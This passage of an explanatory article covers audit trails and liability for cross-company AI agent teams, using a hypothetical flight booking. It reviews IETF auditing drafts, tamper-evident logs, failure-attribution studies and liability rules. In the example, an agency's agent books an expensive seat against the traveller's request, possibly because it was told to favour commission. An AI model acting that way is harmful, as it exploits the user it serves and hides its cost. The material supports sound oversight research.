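- An action record describes an action at the point where it took effect.
- An authorisation transition record notes a change in what an agent may do, such as a new approval or an expiry.

The agents pass on a shared identifier with every request, and each record refers to an earlier one. An auditor can use these links to put the records of three companies in order, although no central system watched the whole booking. The main records might look like this:

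| Time | Type | Kept by | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Interaction | Company that runs the traveller's agent | The traveller asks for "a cheap flight" |
| 14:01 | Delegation | Company that runs the traveller's agent | The agency's agent may book "the best-value flight", with no price limit |
| 14:09 | Interaction | Agency | The airline's agent offers economy at €180 and business class at €1,170, "half price" |
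| 14:12 | Action | Agency | The agency's agent orders the business-class seat |
| 14:20 | Action | Airline | The airline issues the ticket that the agency's agent ordered |

These records already show some of what happened. The traveller asked for a cheap flight, the traveller's agent changed the wording, the agency's agent chose business class after seeing the economy fare, and the airline sold what the agency ordered. The airline's record is particularly useful because it has to include the order as the airline received it. If the agency later claimed to have ordered an economy seat, that record would contradict the claim.

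### Making changes detectable

A company that keeps its own records might rewrite them after a complaint. *EP Architecture* (2026), another individual draft, warns that an operator's log is not enough evidence against an operator that is dishonest or no longer available. It accepts ordinary logs for work within one trusted organisation. For a team that crosses organisations, Kühlewind and Birkholz want an auditing service that is independent of the agents, and a transparency log, which is a list that anyone with access can read and nobody can alter without detection. The process has four steps:

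1. The auditing service signs a record and calculates its hash.
2. It registers the signed hash with the log and stores the record itself elsewhere.
3. The log adds the hash to the end of its list and returns a signed receipt.
4. In a dispute, an auditor calculates the hash of the stored record again and compares it with the one in the log.

If the agency changed "business class" to "economy" in its 14:12 record, the two hashes would no longer match. The check is quick even in a very long log, because such logs usually arrange their hashes in a tree, where each hash above the bottom layer combines two from the layer below. In a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records, proving that a particular record is included takes only 20 hashes.

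The receipt proves that a record existed at a certain time, but not that it was true. If the agency's system recorded an economy order while sending a business-class one, the log would preserve the false record. Remote attestation could show which program wrote it, and the airline's record would show the business-class order. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all conspire. If the airline's service refused, there would at least be a noticeable gap, since the agency's record of the order would have no match.

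Their draft also allows a simpler arrangement, in which each agent has its own store and sends its records to its partner's store over their existing connection. This could suit a team that lasts twenty minutes, because its operators don't have to agree on an outside service first. It requires more trust in the operators, but if the agents sign what they send, the agency can't secretly change a record that the airline also holds.

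### What the records reveal

Records detailed enough to settle a dispute can also expose the traveller, because they may include the original request, personal details and the agent's reasoning. Registering only a hash of each record keeps this material out of the log, but someone could still uncover a short, predictable request by hashing thousands of likely requests and looking for a match. The auditing service could prevent this by adding random data to each record before hashing it. The log entry would still show that an interaction took place at that time.

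The shared identifier creates another risk, because companies can use it to connect a person's activities. The list of agents that travels with it shows who has taken part so far. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a company replace this list with a code before a request leaves its systems, and keep the key in its own audit store. This protects the traveller from the airline, but an auditor then needs help from that company, which may itself be under suspicion, to reconstruct the booking. A neutral store that held the key and released it only in a dispute would reduce the problem, if all sides could agree on one.

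### Where the proposal stands

In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group to develop common record formats and ways to link them (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Thomas Fossati objected on a mailing list that the plan overlapped a good deal with existing groups (IETF message, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*). The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

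The session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco, according to Flanagan. The IETF's agenda reserved 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the proposed group's scope and excluded presentations of particular solutions. The IETF holds such sessions to find out whether people want a working group and can agree on its purpose, but its leadership decides whether to create one. The architecture is still an individual draft with no official standing. It expires on 11 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and the field names in its sample records are placeholders.

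### Finding the step that went wrong

A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can instead fail silently and carry on to a wrong result. In the flight example, the change from "cheap" to "best-value" at 14:01 caused no visible trouble until the airline issued the ticket 19 minutes later.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find such mistakes. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents, and three experts decided which agent and step had caused each failure. This took the experts 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per failure, and each was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

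The researchers then had GPT-4o search the logs for mistakes in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table shows how often GPT-4o was right when it didn't have the correct answer to the team's task.

| Method | Generated teams: right agent | Generated teams: exact step | Hand-built team: right agent | Hand-built team: exact step |
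|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

The logs from the algorithm-generated teams had at most ten steps, and all three methods found the right step in them less often than a random guess would. The hand-built team's logs had up to 130 steps, and the methods almost never found the right step in the longest ones.

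The study's best-known figures are 53.5% accuracy in finding the agent and 14.2% in finding the step. Both are averages that include tests in which GPT-4o was given the correct answer. The first figure comes from reading the whole log, which was the best method for finding the agent, and the second from going one step at a time, which was the best for finding the step.

The methods were more useful across many failures, where all three correctly identified the agent that most often caused the hand-built team to fail. An operator that runs the same team every day could use this to decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't help a traveller disputing a single booking.

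Later studies used the same failures to test other models and methods. *DeFA* (2026) reran the one-step-at-a-time method with three models. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported results from a language model that screened the logs directly.

| Test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best averages | 53.5% | 14.2% |
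| *DeFA*, one step at a time | 41–47% | 22–27% |
| *Error-Propagation Modeling*, direct screening, generated teams | 42.1% | 29.4% |
| *Error-Propagation Modeling*, direct screening, hand-built team | 53.5% | 19.0% |

These methods are simple. The main method in *Error-Propagation Modeling*, which traces how errors spread, found the exact step more often than any other method in the paper's comparison. But every method was still much worse at identifying the step than the agent. One reason, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), is that a guess can name the right agent but the wrong step by that agent. In *DeFA*'s rerun, about 60% of the guesses were within three steps of the correct one. That could save a human investigator time on a log of 100 steps, but it is almost useless on a log of five.

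Researchers have also created failures with a known cause by adding one error to a successful run and keeping the result only if the team then failed. The benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 such runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). But an artificial error can leave clues that a real one wouldn't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one group of these runs the agent's written reasoning stopped after the added error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but lost up to 99 points when the researchers added more reasoning after the error. High scores on artificial failures are therefore weak evidence that a model could settle a real dispute.

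In *POIROT* (2026), the agents audit their own team. In the flight example, they would have to do this before disbanding, when the traveller might not yet have noticed a problem. The agency's agent might also have instructions that protect the agency.

### Why a complete log doesn't settle causation

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Testing this means keeping everything before the mistake, replacing the mistake with the correct action, and letting the later steps change accordingly. The result can't be read directly from a log, because a log contains only what happened.

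Both mistakes in the flight example may be decisive. If the traveller's agent had asked for "the cheapest flight", the agency's agent would probably have booked the economy seat. If the agency's agent had inferred that few people would call a €1,170 seat good value when another cost €180, the booking would also have been right. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive mistake in such cases, which would blame the traveller's agent. That is reasonable for repairing software, where it makes sense to start with the first fault. It would be an unfair rule for refunds, because the agency's agent saw both fares and the agency may have earned a larger commission on the expensive one.

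Failures with several causes are easy to produce. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes a dataset of 9,533 failed runs with 24,843 added errors, or about 2.6 per run. Experts also disagree about causes. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), they first judged each failure independently, and their agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused it and 0.64 on which step did, where 1 is perfect agreement.

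More detailed records help investigators. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), *Seeing the Whole Elephant* found improvements of up to 76.5% when investigators had the agents' inputs and surroundings as well as their outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* also lets an investigator rerun the team with one step changed, which tests a cause more directly than reading the records does.

One rerun proves little, though, because an agent may act differently each time. Suppose an investigator reruns the booking many times from 14:01. With nothing corrected, it goes wrong 40% of the time. With the instruction corrected it goes wrong 10% of the time, and with only the agency's choice corrected, 2%. If neither correction ever spoils a booking that would have gone well, the share of failures that each would have prevented is

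instruction: (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 75%

agency's choice: (0.40 − 0.02) / 0.40 = 95%.

The shares add up to 170% because many of the failures needed both mistakes, so correcting either one would have prevented them. The shares show that both mistakes mattered, but they can't be used as shares of a bill. The reruns would also need the same fares, the same versions of the models and the cooperation of all three companies. A single operator could arrange such reruns for its own team much more easily.

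### Who is liable now?

Flanagan suggests that liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents, but leaves open who should pay when an agent exceeds its user's budget. The agent can't pay because it has no money or legal personality. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it involved one company's chatbot rather than a chain of three companies.

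An agent's actions can also bind its user. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. Where this rule applies, the fact that a program bought the ticket may not be enough to let the traveller cancel it. The traveller would then need a claim against the company that ran one of the agents.

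Users can reasonably bear the cost of their own mistakes, such as giving the wrong date. But a traveller can't inspect a travel agency's AI agent, and making travellers pay for the agent's mistakes would give the agency little reason to correct them. Operators are better placed to bear that cost because they choose the models, write the instructions, set the spending limits and can test the result.

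Developers can fix a fault in a model for thousands of operators at once, and they usually have more money than operators. But a developer may not know that an agency has told its agent to favour fares with a high commission. If the developer had to pay for the resulting bookings, the agency could keep the commission without bearing the cost. Developers' liability therefore works best for faults in the model itself, though it is still difficult to establish whether such a fault was the cause.

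The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI systems, without proof that they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial losses. It would therefore help a traveller whose agent destroyed their photographs more than one whose agent bought an expensive ticket.

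In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In the flight example, liability would depend heavily on the words "unintended" and "third parties". An agent that chose business class because the agency had told it to maximise commission was doing what its operator intended. The developer of the traveller's agent could also argue that the traveller, as its user, is not a third party.

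### One company pays first

In construction, a customer can usually hold the prime contractor responsible for the whole building, including work by subcontractors the customer never met. Similarly, under EU rules on package holidays, the organiser is responsible for every service in the package, even if another company provides it. A flight on its own is not a package, so the traveller in this example couldn't rely on those rules, but a contract or a new law could apply the same principle.

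Under such a rule, the company that runs the traveller's agent would settle the claim, because it accepted the original request. If the traveller still takes the flight, a fair refund would be €990, the difference between the two fares. The traveller would only have to show the request and the ticket, not which agent made which mistake.

The company could then use the records to claim from the agency. The agency should probably pay the larger part, because its agent had seen the cheap fare and could have asked what "best value" meant. The company should bear some of the loss, because its agent changed the traveller's words and set no price limit. The airline should pay nothing, since its record shows it sold the seat it was asked for. No calculation gives the exact split, so it makes sense for companies that often work together to agree on one beforehand.

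An agreed split would also save money on small claims. If an expert costs €60 an hour and takes as long as Zhang and colleagues' experts did, each investigation costs about €27. That is worthwhile for a loss of €990, but for a loss of €10 the companies would do better to pay the refund and divide it by a fixed rule.

Paying first could be expensive for the company that runs the traveller's agent. If 1% of bookings lead to a €990 refund, the average cost is €9.90 per booking, almost as much as the €10 worth of effort the service saves the traveller. Some companies would raise their prices or stop booking flights. But the rule would also give them a strong reason to set spending limits. With the €250 cap from the earlier example, the traveller could overpay by at most €70, so the average cost would be at most €0.70 per booking.

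### When a company has no records

A company may refuse to keep records because they could be used against it. Courts have faced a similar problem with temporary human teams. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (California, 1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with a serious shoulder injury. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court held that everyone who had controlled his body or the instruments could be required to explain what had happened, which put pressure on the only people who knew.

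A court or contract could treat missing records in the same way. If the agency couldn't produce its record from 14:12, it would have to pay unless it could show by other means that its agent had not caused the loss. The EU directive has a similar rule, under which a court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence.

This gives companies a reason to keep records, but not necessarily honest ones. It could also be hard on a small agency that lost its records in a computer failure. Storing a signed copy with an independent service would protect the agency and make its records more believable.

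### When a company has no money

A clear rule about who pays is of little use if the operator can't pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, and it affects how careful a company is as well as who gets compensation. Suppose a one-person agency has €5,000, and each year there is a 1% chance that its agent will make a mistake costing customers €100,000, perhaps by booking a conference on the wrong dates. The expected harm is €1,000 a year, but the owner can lose only the €5,000, an expected loss of €50 a year. A €200 safeguard that removed the risk would save customers much more than it cost, but the owner would lose money by buying it.

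Prime-contractor responsibility helps if the company that pays first is richer than the agency. That company then has a reason to check the agency's finances before sending it work. A deposit helps too, but an agency with €5,000 could not afford one large enough to cover a €100,000 mistake.

Insurance can cover a rare, large loss without locking up so much money. If the insurer charged the expected loss plus 25% for its own costs, the agency would pay €1,250 a year without the safeguard. An insurer that could verify the safeguard would charge much less, so the €200 would be worth spending for the owner. If the insurer couldn't tell careful agencies from careless ones, it would charge them all the same premium, and the owner would again have little reason to buy the safeguard.

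Insurers have reason to be cautious, because an agency can change its model overnight, which makes past claims a poor guide to future ones, and a fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a company can't assume that its ordinary liability policy covers its agents. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing. An agency that deliberately steers travellers towards bookings that pay it high commissions might have no cover when its customers claim, so a deposit would still be useful.

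The traveller's agent can't investigate an unknown agency's finances during a twenty-minute booking. It could ask for a credential, signed by an insurer, that states what the policy covers and its limit, and go to another agency if this one has none.
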